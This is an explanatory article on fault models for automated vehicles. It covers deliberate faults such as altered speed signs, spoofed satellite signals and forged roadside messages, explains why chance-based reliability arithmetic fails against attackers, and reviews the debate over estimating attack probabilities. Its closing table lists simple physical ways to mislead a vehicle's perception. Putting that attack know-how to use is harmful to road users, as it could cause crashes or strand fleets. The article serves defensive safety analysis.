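# Malicious fault models for automated vehicles: deliberate alteration of the environment, sensors and data feeds

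## Fault models and the place of deliberate attacks in them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human supervising. Before engineers can argue that an ADS is safe, they have to list the faults that its design must tolerate and the safety argument must cover. They call this list a fault model. Most entries are breakages or mistakes, such as a dead camera, a blown tyre or a bug in the braking software. Others are malicious faults, which a person introduces on purpose to cause harm or disruption, for example by repainting a lane line, sending a false satellite signal to the vehicle's receiver, or forging a radio warning about ice.

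### From an altered sign to a speeding car

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. Much of safety engineering follows these definitions. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or judged cause of the error.

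For example, someone might alter a 50 km/h speed limit sign so that the vehicle's software reads it as 80. The altered sign is the fault. The software then stores 80 as the limit in its model of the road, and this wrong value is the error. The failure occurs when the vehicle speeds up to 80, even if the street is empty and nobody is hurt. Driving too fast for the road is also a hazard, which in safety engineering means a vehicle-level condition that can lead to harm.

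Many errors never cause a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. The first is redundancy. The vehicle may carry a digital map that gives 50 for the same street, and the software may use the lower figure. The second is that the system may never use the wrong value. For example, a slow lorry ahead may hold the vehicle to 40 until the next sign overwrites the 80.

An error in an AI component does not always make the vehicle fail. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang et al., 2022) surveys 53 papers on attacks against the AI components of automated vehicles and on defences. It notes that a missed object may be too far away to matter for emergency braking, and that tracking software may bridge a brief miss. Only 25.4% of the works it tallied tested what the whole vehicle did. The rest measured errors, from which vehicle failures can only be inferred.

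What counts as the fault also depends on where one draws the system boundary. The output "80" is a failure of the sign reader and an external fault for the planner, which chooses the speed. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which each component's failure becomes the next one's fault.

An external fault can usually do harm only if an internal fault lets it. The 2004 paper calls this internal fault a vulnerability. In the example, the vulnerability is that the sign reader can mistake the altered sign for an 80. A vandal caused the external fault and a developer who meant no harm caused the internal one, which is the only one the manufacturer can repair. If the sign is a perfect counterfeit that would also fool a human, the sign reader has worked correctly. The internal fault is then in the specification, which was written as if every sign were genuine. Avižienis and colleagues count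 such omissions in the description of the environment as specification faults.

### What a fault model is for

Koopman (2003), in *Elements of the Self-Healing System Problem Space*, treats a stated fault model as a basic requirement for any fault-tolerant system, because nobody can check whether a system survives the faults it should unless its designers state what those faults are.

The classic example of a fault model comes from chip testing. Test engineers assume that a manufacturing defect has left one signal line permanently at 0 or 1. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If its first input is stuck at 1, setting the inputs to 0 and 1 exposes the defect, because a sound gate outputs 0 and this one outputs 1. A circuit with *n* lines has only 2*n* possible faults of this kind, so a computer can simulate them all and calculate the share that a set of test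 patterns catches, which is called the fault coverage.

The stuck-at model is useful because it leaves so much out. It does not include two wires that touch, a transistor that never conducts, or a design mistake shared by every copy of the chip. Touching wires have a separate model, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of wires, so engineers usually consider only neighbours. Coverage of 100% therefore refers only to the faults that someone chose to include in the model.

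Avižienis and colleagues separate two ways in which fault tolerance falls short. First, a protective mechanism may miss some of the faults on the list. They express its coverage as the conditional probability that it works, given that a fault of the stated class has occurred. Second, the list may not match the faults that occur in service, and then even a mechanism with perfect coverage protects against the wrong faults. For example, two identical front cameras tolerate a cracked lens, on the assumption that lenses crack independently. But if both photograph the same altered sign, the same software reads 80 from both images. The altered sign is a common-cause fault, a single cause that makes several supposedly independent parts fail together.

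Koopman describes a fault model by five characteristics, and the altered sign gives awkward answers to most of them:

- **Duration.** The alteration lasts until a road crew replaces the sign, but each vehicle meets it for only a few seconds.
- **Manifestation.** The faulty part does not crash or fall silent. It delivers a plausible number.
- **Source.** A person did it, so wear and tear is the wrong picture.
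- **Granularity.** The fault affects one small function in each vehicle, and it does so in every similar vehicle that passes.
- **Expected profile.** Koopman distinguishes random and independent faults from correlated ones and from intentional ones. The sign is intentional, and across a fleet it is correlated too.

He also filled in his scheme for three research systems of the time, and the source entry for each covers only non-malicious faults. That was a fair choice for those projects. Writing the fault model down is useful here because it lets a reader see at once that malicious faults are left out.

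### Malicious and non-malicious faults

Intentional malicious faults entered the standard vocabulary fairly early. Avižienis and colleagues trace the class to a 1992 book, and by 2004 they thought that studying only non-malicious faults covered just part of the problem.

Their taxonomy classifies faults by eight two-way distinctions. A fault arises during development or during use. It is internal or external to the system, natural or human-made, in hardware or in software, and permanent or transient. The other three distinctions concern the people behind it: whether their objective was malicious, whether they acted deliberately, and whether the cause was an accident or incompetence. Most of the 256 possible combinations make no sense; for example, a fault caused by a cosmic ray cannot have a malicious objective. The taxonomy keeps 31 combinations, six of which are malicious.

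A fault can be deliberate without being malicious. A developer who drops the cross-check between sign and map to save computing time acts deliberately and introduces a fault, but does not wish to harm anyone. A road worker who forgets to take down a temporary sign acts neither deliberately nor maliciously. The taxonomy does not classify malicious faults by deliberateness, because a malicious objective already implies intent. It divides them into malicious logic, such as viruses and hidden trapdoors, and intrusion attempts, which come from outside during use and may work by physical means such as heat or radiation. The altered sign is closest to an intrusion attempt, since it is an external, human-made, malicious fault that occurs during use. According to the taxonomy, a malicious external fault is called an attack in security language.

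The definition of a malicious fault does not cover every deliberate alteration of the environment. It requires an aim to alter how the system functions, so a teenager who paints over a sign for fun, with no vehicle in mind, has hardly committed one, even though the camera receives the same image as it would in an attack. Motive still matters to the designer because someone who wants a crash can choose the place and time, and can try again after the manufacturer has changed the software.

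*SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bulusu, 2025) also classifies faults by origin, as unintentional, adversarial or "control-semantic". Control-semantic faults arise when the software's model of the machine no longer matches the machine, for example when a drone takes on a heavier load but keeps its old control settings. Bulusu defines a fault more narrowly than the 2004 definition does, as a deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal. This fits a jammed sensor better than a repainted sign, because a camera that accurately records a false sign shows no deviation. The 2004 definition is better suited to attacks on the road itself, though Bulusu's scheme does allow for disturbances that begin in the physical world.

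### Fault model and threat model

Security engineers instead write a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what access, knowledge and resources, and for what purpose. Shen and colleagues classify published attacks in much the same way. The researchers behind the attacks assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the system in 66.7% of cases and no inside knowledge in 9.3%. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) uses STRIDE for its threat model. STRIDE is a checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) combines STRIDE with CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, to help analysts trace the path from an attacker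 to the damage.

For the altered sign, a threat model might describe a person on foot who wants to cause a crash and has no access to the vehicle or knowledge of its software. The fault model would describe only the resulting error, a stored speed limit that is 30 km/h too high, passes every format check, and stays wrong until the next sign. That description would be the same if a storm had turned a side road's sign to face the vehicle, or if a map supplier had mistyped the figure.

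Engineers use the threat model to decide which wrong values to include in the fault model, and especially which ones to expect together. An attacker who can forge one radio message can often forge fifty, so a set of errors that would almost never coincide by chance may belong in the fault model as a single entry. But a team should not remove a fault, such as a wrong speed limit, because it cannot think of anyone who would bother to cause it. The fault model would then also omit wrong speed limits caused by storms or typing mistakes.

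The word "threat" can confuse readers of both literatures. Avižienis and colleagues use it for faults, errors and failures collectively, while security engineers mostly use it for something that has not yet happened.

### Three ways in

An ADS works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) take sensor readings. Localisation software works out where the vehicle is, and perception software turns the readings into a scene of lanes, signs, vehicles and pedestrians. Sensor fusion combines several sensors' readings into one estimate of the vehicle's position or surroundings. Prediction software estimates where other road users will go next, planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

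As of 2022, according to Shen and colleagues, industry mostly built its systems in such separate stages and used single end-to-end neural networks only for demonstrations. The choice of design matters little here, because a single network takes in the same inputs.

Attackers who cannot get inside the vehicle's computers can still change the physical surroundings, interfere with a sensor's signal, or send false data. The false data may arrive in a map or weather feed, or over V2X, the radio messages between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. Many of the attacks on sensors and data are spoofing, which means presenting a false signal or message so that the receiver takes it for a real one. Any of the three methods can give the vehicle the same wrong speed limit.

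| Entry point | What the attacker changes | One route to a wrong speed limit | What still works as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical surroundings | A sign, a marking or an object | The software reads an altered sign as 80 | The camera |
| Sensor signal | The signal that the sensor measures | A spoofed satellite signal shifts the vehicle's estimated position to a nearby motorway, and the software looks up the limit there | The signs and the map |
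| Data received from outside | A message, a map or a warning | A forged roadside message gives the limit as 80 | The signs and the sensors |

The last column shows why ordinary diagnostics help so little. A camera self-test passes in the first case, and every sensor passes in the third. Satellite positioning could go in either of the lower rows. Avižienis and colleagues list it as infrastructure, along with time signals, while Shen and colleagues class attacks on it as sensor attacks. The second classification fits better here because the attacker targets a receiver on the vehicle.

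Research has not covered attacks on the environment, sensors and data feeds evenly. Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues catalogued, 63.0% used the physical surroundings and 27.8% used a sensor's signal, while 11.1% needed access to the system's own software or training data, which puts them outside the table. None of their eleven attack types is a forged message from another vehicle or from the roadside, partly because the survey looked only at AI components. Messages from these sources still reach the driving software. The design in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) exchanges data with other vehicles, infrastructure and the cloud, and merges external data with sensor readings into one model of the world.

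### What the driver used to do

With ordinary driver assistance, the driver handles many of the faults. A driver who passes a speed limit sign reading 80 outside a primary school will probably suspect a prank and slow down anyway. On the industry's scale of automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, the driver must watch the road throughout at Level 2 and must take over on request at Level 3. Vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 don't need a driver's seat, so there may be no driver to notice such a fault.

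In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) conclude that where a safety standard relied on the human driver to help contain a fault, the ADS must take over that role and also detect and diagnose the fault. The paper is a checklist of what validation should cover, based on their experience with autonomous vehicle projects. Its part on fault management has three headings. System limitations include external information from other vehicles or infrastructure that is incomplete, incorrect, corrupted or unavailable. System faults include perception failures and map data that is wrong, missing or stale. Fault responses include withstanding attacks, among them the compromise of infrastructure or other vehicles.

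The list covers deliberate acts under three headings. One includes attacks as something the vehicle must withstand, and the other two include the faults an attacker would cause, without mentioning motive. Altered signs are not listed separately, though "compromised infrastructure" can include them. The paper describes the list as almost certainly incomplete. It also warns against dismissing a combination of circumstances as unlikely, because in a large fleet unlikely events keep happening to some vehicle.

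The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the ADS is designed to drive. An automated taxi service, for example, might operate only in one city and not in snow. The ODD helps determine what the manufacturer is responsible for. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* uses it to limit the scope of the safety case, provided that the manufacturer can ensure the vehicle stays within the ODD.

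A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless systems that build on this approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also calls for a safety case. Under the draft UN text, the manufacturer has to show in the safety case that it has identified the hazards and dealt with them, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The safety case will therefore not cover any fault that the fault model omits.

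A manufacturer could exclude vandalism from the ODD by declaring that the vehicle drives only where the signs are genuine, but the vehicle would still have to detect false signs. Koopman and Fratrik's conditions require it either to operate safely throughout its ODD or to recognise that it has left the ODD and limit the danger. A false sign would put the vehicle outside this ODD, and the vehicle could recognise that only by detecting that the sign was false.

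## Why a deliberate fault cannot be treated as a chance event

A manufacturer might instead leave the altered speed limit sign out of its fault model as too improbable to matter. Suppose one sign in 10,000 is altered, the software misreads one altered sign in ten, and the digital map lacks the correct limit on one street in 100. Multiplying these gives 0.0000001, or one uncorrected misreading for every ten million signs a vehicle passes.

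Multiplying the probabilities that a sign is damaged, that the software misreads it, and that the map has a gap there is reasonable when the damage comes from storms or rust. But a person who wants the vehicle to speed can choose an alteration that the software misreads and make it on a street where the map has a gap. Each probability is then close to 1, even though the vehicle and the map have not changed. The multiplication is valid only if faults arrive at a stable rate, the protections fail independently, and faults are not concentrated where the system is weak, and an attacker can violate all three conditions.

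### A stable rate

Engineers often estimate the rate of a rare failure from a long period of normal use. The slides *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) apply the standard formula to road testing. If crashes occur at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving *t* miles without one is R(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*). The slides use New York's medallion taxis for comparison. By their figures, the fleet drives about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. To show that an ADS does at least as well, a manufacturer would need to drive it roughly three times that distance, some 400 million miles, without a critical crash. A fleet that crashed at the taxi rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting that far, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

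The slides state beside the formula that it assumes representative testing and random, independent faults. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, call the assumption about faults a significant limitation of any argument from field testing, because some failures are neither random nor independent.

If nobody attacked the fleet during those 400 million miles, that mileage is very weak evidence about λ in the month after someone publishes a working attack method. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) notes that a system might run indefinitely without a security breach as long as no attack is present, whereas reliability engineers usually assume that a system is always open to accidental failure. The mileage does have some value for graffiti by people with no vehicle in mind,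 because such graffiti probably appears at a fairly steady rate and ordinary driving shows how the vehicle copes with it.

### Two channels and one act

Redundancy is the usual protection against rare failures. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each fail with probability 0.0001 in a given hour. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour with probability 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or once in 100 million hours.

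When one act defeats both channels, the rate of joint failure is the attack rate times the chance of success. If there is one attempt per 10,000 hours and half of attempts succeed, the rate is 0.00005 per hour, which is 5,000 times the figure for independent failures. Making each channel ten times more reliable against accidental breakdown would not change this result, because the calculation does not include the channels' separate failure rates. Experiments are needed to determine whether a single object or signal can defeat both channels.

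Multiplying the two rates is risky even when nobody is attacking. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe experiments in which separately developed software channels did not fail independently. The explanation is that some demands, meaning occasions on which the system must act, are difficult for both channels. If θ is a channel's probability of failing on a particular demand, the probability that channels A and B both fail on a randomly selected demand is

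P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the channels' average failure probabilities and the covariance measures how far the same demands trouble both.

For example, suppose that 1% of demands are difficult, say because heavy spray hides the road, and that each of two channels fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and on none of the others. Each channel's average failure probability is then 0.001, and multiplying the two averages gives a joint failure probability of 0.000001. If the channels fail independently on difficult demands, the true probability is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, a hundred times higher. An attacker who can produce the difficult condition at will raises it to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, ten thousand times the estimate from the averages.

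Littlewood and Rushby propose a design that avoids part of this problem. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails, while channel B is so simple that its developers can plausibly claim it has no faults at all. The probability that the system fails on a random demand is then at most *p*_A times the probability that B is imperfect. The design still helps against an attacker, but less. If the attacker always chooses demands on which A fails, *p*_A drops out of the product, leaving only the probability that B is imperfect. Even a perfect B is only guaranteed to meet its requirements, which may not cover false inputs.

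Safety analysts also rely on chance when they decide how many simultaneous failures to consider. Under the single-failure criterion, no single component's failure may lead to an unacceptable outcome, and many analysts do not examine combinations of failures. The industrial-security firm Langner points out that an attacker has good reason to manipulate several components together, because this violates the design's assumption that only one fails at a time.

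### One weak site among 5,000

Suppose that 0.1% of the sites an ADS might pass are vulnerable, meaning that a small alteration there would make the vehicle drive dangerously. A site picked at random is vulnerable with probability 0.001. In a city with 5,000 sites, each vulnerable independently of the others, the probability that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 0.993, and the expected number is five. Even a town with 700 sites is slightly more likely than not to have at least one.

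A falling branch hits a vulnerable site with probability 0.001, but for an attacker who can find and choose such a site, the probability is much closer to 0.993.

The attacker has to find a vulnerable site first. If exactly five sites in the city are vulnerable, an attacker who tries the city's sites in random order will need about 830 attempts on average to find one, which would deter most people. But the attacker doesn't have to search on the road. Littlewood and colleagues count learning about a system off-line, or on an entirely different system, as part of an attacker's effort. An attacker who knows what makes a site vulnerable, such as a gap in the map, can also skip most of the sites.

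The assumption that sites are vulnerable independently of one another is a simplification. Weak sites may well share a cause, such as an unusual sign design, in which case some cities would have none and others dozens. A manufacturer that finds one weak site should look for similar ones before treating it as an isolated case.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). Engineers who follow the standard rate a hazard and the situation in which it occurs together on three scales.

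| Rating | What engineers estimate | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people would be hurt | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | How often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could injure someone | E0, incredibly unlikely | E4, high probability |
| Controllability | How likely a driver is to prevent the injury | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable |

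The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how strict the development process must be. S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D. Each step down on any one scale generally lowers the level by one, and below A ordinary quality management is enough.

A vehicle might drive 30 km/h too fast into a sharp bend on an icy night. A crash could kill, so the severity is S3, and nobody could prevent it, so the controllability is C3. If icy nights are very rare in the vehicle's city, the exposure is E1 and the failure is rated ASIL A. If the dangerous situation arose on most journeys, the higher exposure alone would raise the rating of the same failure to ASIL D.

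Exposure scales down the risk assigned to a danger by the share of driving in which it could hurt someone. This is valid only if the fault occurs independently of the driving situation, as when a connector happens to come loose. An attacker can wait until the vehicle reaches an icy bend, so if an attack takes place, the attacker determines the probability that it happens there.

Rating every attack E4 would hide differences between attacks. An attack that works only on icy nights is less of a threat than one that works at any time, because the attacker has to wait and may lose interest or get caught. Security engineers therefore rate attacks by attack feasibility, which covers the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs.

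Controllability poses a separate problem, even without malice. Koopman and Widen call it "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew, and Koopman and Wagner ask in their slides what value full autonomy should get. C3 is the cautious choice because no driver can intervene. An engineer could argue for a better rating because the vehicle can stop by itself, but would have to show that the attack leaves that ability intact.

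Severity is the part of an accident analysis that applies best to attacks, because the injuries in a crash depend on speed, mass and who is in the way. But an engineer rating an attack should assume it happens in the worst place the attacker could plausibly choose, perhaps a school crossing, while an accident analysis might assume a typical street.

Koopman and Widen also observe that engineers in the industry tend to assess hazards one at a time, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to examine how the risks of unrelated hazards relate. This is often harmless when faults are accidental, but an attacker may cause two faults together.

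### Repetition, copying and shared software

A successful attack makes further attacks more likely because people learn from it, whereas a broken wire in one car does not make wires in other cars more likely to break. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300, even if the attacker learns nothing between attempts. After the first success, the attacker can repeat what worked until someone replaces the altered sign or changes the software. Other people can copy it with far less effort.

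Shared software changes how failures are distributed, even when the average rate stays the same. If each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 fails independently with probability 0.0001 per hour, the fleet averages one failure every ten hours, nearly always involving a single vehicle. If instead there is a 0.0001 probability per hour that one false message stops the whole fleet, the average is the same, but all 1,000 vehicles fail at once, about every 14 months. A city that can tow one stranded vehicle will struggle with a thousand, especially if ambulances need the same streets.

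Fleets have already had common-cause failures without being attacked. Koopman and Widen describe numerous mass strandings of robotaxis. One was attributed to a loss of communications after a concert overloaded the mobile phone network, although the vehicles were on a street not involved in the event. If a fleet stops when the network is busy, someone could exploit that dependency on purpose.

### The case for estimating attack probabilities

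Probability may still have a place in the analysis of attacks. Some risk analysts think so, and their arguments come largely from work on terrorism. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), defends the use of attack probabilities by the US Department of Homeland Security against criticism from a National Research Council committee.

Ezell and colleagues treat probability as a degree of belief. On this view, "a 10% chance of an attack this year" does not mean that attacks arrive like buses. It records how strongly an analyst expects one, given the available evidence, and the analyst can revise it. They express risk as

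Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C,

where P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S|A) is the probability that it succeeds if it happens, and C is the loss if it succeeds. They concede that P(A) is the hardest of the three to estimate. Experts find it easier to say which of two attacks is more likely than to give either a number.

They also argue that refusing to use numbers does not remove the guesswork. In 1951, American intelligence analysts described a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked his co-authors, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. The phrase "unlikely vandalism" in a vehicle's hazard log could hide just as much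 disagreement.

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries adapt. They propose estimating the probability of an attack against a baseline of current defences and intentions, then estimating it again when the defences change. They see no fundamental difference between this and conditioning the probability of a natural hazard on what one knows. They admit that it is nearly impossible to tell whether an adversary has noticed a new defence and responded to it, so they suggest showing decision-makers the revised estimate beside the baseline rather than in its place.

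Much useful work does not need P(A), the probability of an attack. An engineer can assume that an attack occurs and estimate how likely a given alteration is to succeed and how much harm would follow. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) places threat likelihood fourth among five phases of assessment, after scenarios, consequences and vulnerability, and before the comparison of costs and benefits.

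Littlewood and colleagues address the missing rate differently, by replacing time with effort, which covers the attacker's money, hours, skill and experience. The effort needed to breach a system then takes the place of a part's time to failure, and a security claim might be that the system resists an attack of a given effort with a given probability. Calculating a yearly rate would also require knowing how much effort attackers spend over time. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately leave this out because it is hard to learn and depends more on the system's surroundings than on the system itself.

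Suppose that an attack on a vehicle's sign reader succeeds 5% of the time after a day's effort and 50% of the time after a month's. If attackers make 100 one-day attempts and two one-month attempts in a year, about six succeed. The expected number changes when more people try, but the chance of success for a given effort does not, so the manufacturer can hope to measure it. However, that chance can also change without any change to the vehicle. If someone publishes a method that raises the success rate of a day's effort to 50%, the expected number of successes rises to 51.

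Littlewood and colleagues called their proposal tentative and advised starting with systems that had modest security requirements, because only those would be breached often enough to study. A driverless vehicle is a much harder case. In a follow-up, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) ran two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward.

Probabilistic models of vehicles under attack also exist. In *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks*, Kosari, Popov and Roy (2023) represent driving as random movement between a few states: no hazard, a hazard that the vehicle detects, a hazard that it misses or detects late, and an accident. Attacks arrive at random, and a successful one degrades either the perception system or the safety monitor, an independent device that should step in when other components fail. Kosari and colleagues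 tested five kinds of damage, first one at a time and then together.

Without attacks, the probability of an accident within 100 hours was about 0.4%. Making the monitor fail ten times as often on correctly detected hazards raised it to 14%. None of the other four kinds of damage made a noticeable difference alone. All five together pushed the probability above 90%, far more than the sum of their separate effects. Kosari and colleagues conclude that assuming an attacker will exploit only one weakness is "very hard to justify".

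The model's figures for road hazards come from public datasets. With no data on attacks, it assumes one attempt every ten hours, half of them successful. At that rate about 99% of vehicles would suffer a successful attack within 100 hours, so the 14% and the 90% in effect describe what happens once an attack has succeeded. Read that way, the model usefully suggests that damage to the monitor matters most and that combinations need separate study. It gives no evidence about how often attacks will cause real vehicles to crash.

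### Adversaries who adapt to the estimate

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) questions the formula that Ezell and colleagues later defended, partly because it leaves out correlations between its terms. Suppose that an alteration at one site would succeed with probability 0.8 on half of all nights and could not succeed on the others, and that an attacker strikes on every vulnerable night and no others. The formula multiplies the average attack probability of 0.5 by the average vulnerability of 0.4 to give 0.2, but the real chance of a successful attack per night is 0.4. A second site with an attack probability of 0.5 and a constant vulnerability of 0.5 scores 0.25. The formula therefore ranks the second site as more dangerous, although a successful attack is more likely at the first.

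Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that estimating the probability of an attack can change that probability, whereas an earthquake is unaffected by seismologists' estimates. If experts rank five attacks from most to least likely and the attacker learns the ranking, the attacker may avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look unpromising. The attacker then picks the third, so the attacks the experts thought most likely have a probability of zero. A different attacker, unsure what will work, may pick whatever the experts rated most likely to succeed. In that case a random ranking would have predicted the attack equally well, because the attacker would have followed it too.

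Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender does not know. Brown and Cox imagine two possible attacks, A with a 0.3 probability of success and B with 0.6. A successful attack would kill a million people if the defender had not prepared for it. Preparing for only one of the attacks would cut its toll to 100,000, while preparing for both would cut the toll of either to 200,000. Because B is more likely to succeed, a defender using a conventional analysis would expect B and spend all the money preparing for it.

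The prediction holds only if the attacker learns nothing more. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they find it won't and switch to A. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from Brown and Cox's figures. In its last row, the attacker can investigate both attacks and prefers A if both would work.

| What the attacker can find out in advance | All defence on B | Defence split between A and B |
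|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender usually does not know which row applies. Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows, called an uncertainty set, and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. Here that defence is to split the money, which loses 60,000 expected lives if the attacker learns nothing and saves 198,000 if the attacker learns everything. A vehicle manufacturer faces a similar choice between better sign reading and better checks on radio messages.

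Records of past attacks can also mislead. In another of their invented examples, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so a defender would naturally focus on stopping A. But skilled attackers had mostly used A and unskilled ones mostly B. Skilled attackers succeeded 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, while unskilled attackers succeeded 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. A defence that pushed attackers from A to B would therefore roughly double their success rate. A manufacturer could make the same mistake with its logs of tampering incidents, because it will rarely know who was behind them.

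Ezell replied that analysts already take the adversary's knowledge into account and that toy examples do not show how the alternatives would work at scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right on both points, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula misleads in practice, and they offer less evidence on that. They cite research in which experts predicting political and military events did slightly worse than chance, but vandalism of road signs is more common than war, so its past frequency may be a better guide to future incidents.

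The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Ezell and colleagues accept that defences change attack probabilities, and Brown and Cox accept that one can model an attacker's future information. Cox's preferred alternative, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. That requires assumptions about what attackers want and know, which can be as wrong as a guessed probability but are easier for a reviewer to see and dispute. The two sides still disagree about whether a single number for P(A) can support a decision when the attacker may know more than the analyst. It seems unlikely to do so for a vehicle on a public road, where anyone can study the signs and many people can study the vehicle.

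### What an attack number can and cannot do

An estimate of attack likelihood can help a manufacturer decide where to spend money first, especially if the decision stays the same over a wide range of estimates. Suppose a false message that strands a fleet would cost $5 million, and a defence costing $200,000 a year would cut its chance of success from 40% to 10%. The defence would save $1.5 million per attempt on average, so it pays for itself if attempts occur more than about once every seven and a half years. People who disagree about the true rate only have to judge whether it is above or below that threshold. They should also ask whether the defence would simply drive attackers to an easier attack.

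The same estimate cannot justify removing a fault from the fault model. Anyone who multiplies a guessed attack rate by sensor failure rates and declares the product negligible is again assuming that attacks occur at a stable rate and independently of sensor failures. The estimate also becomes outdated quickly, since a new defence, a published attack method or a larger fleet can each change the attack rate.

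Including a fault in the model does not oblige the manufacturer to defeat it at any price. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* presents a comparison that puts the risk of death from terrorism near that from home appliances, which kill about 200 people a year in the United States. The comparison's conclusion is that terrorism outside war zones does not justify substantially more spending. Observed frequency is a fair check on spending driven by fear, but it is a weaker guide for driverless vehicles, because attackers have had few of them to target and the number of past attacks may be a poor predictor of attacks on a larger fleet.

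There are also attacks that no reasonable design can protect against. A paving stone dropped from a bridge can kill the occupants of any car, and a manufacturer that lists this act may accept the risk and give its reasons. For other attacks, it may be enough to limit the harm, for example by capping the speed wherever the sign and the map disagree. Brown and Cox likewise favour investing in resilience, the ability to keep working or recover quickly after a disruption, over guessing where the next attack will occur.

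Defences can also cause harm. According to Koopman and Widen, the San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency operations, some of which may have involved vehicles that had stopped to avoid a crash. A vehicle that stopped at every suspicious sign would be safe from false speed limits, but anyone could make it block a street by altering a sign with a marker pen.

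## Altered signs, signals, road markings and roadside objects

*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls altering a sign or road marking an indirect attack on perception, as opposed to a direct attack on a sensor.

Some indirect attacks are crude enough for anyone to carry out, such as removing a stop sign, hanging a bag over it, swapping it for another sign or painting over a lane line. These changes destroy or replace information that all traffic relies on, so they often mislead people as well. A more skilled attacker can compute a pattern that makes a neural network misread a sign that people still read correctly.

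### Crude changes and the harm they have done

| Change | Likely driving error | Would it mislead a human driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes or covers a stop sign | The vehicle enters the junction without stopping | Often, if the driver does not know the junction |
| Someone swaps a speed limit sign for a higher one | The vehicle drives too fast | Yes, if the figure is plausible for the road |
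| Someone paints out a lane line and draws another | The vehicle drifts into the next lane or off the road | Often at night, less so when kerbs and traffic show the true lane |
| Someone covers a green light and lights the red | The vehicle stops for no reason | Yes |
| Someone reprograms an electronic message sign | The vehicle slows or changes route, if its software reads such signs | Only if the message is believable |
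| Someone puts a traffic cone on the bonnet | The vehicle stays where it is | No, the driver would get out and remove it |

An ADS may cope better than a person with a missing stop sign. If its map records the sign, it can stop at a junction where a driver new to the area would see no reason to. The map doesn't help with temporary signs at roadworks, and the ADS can't remove a cone as a human driver could.

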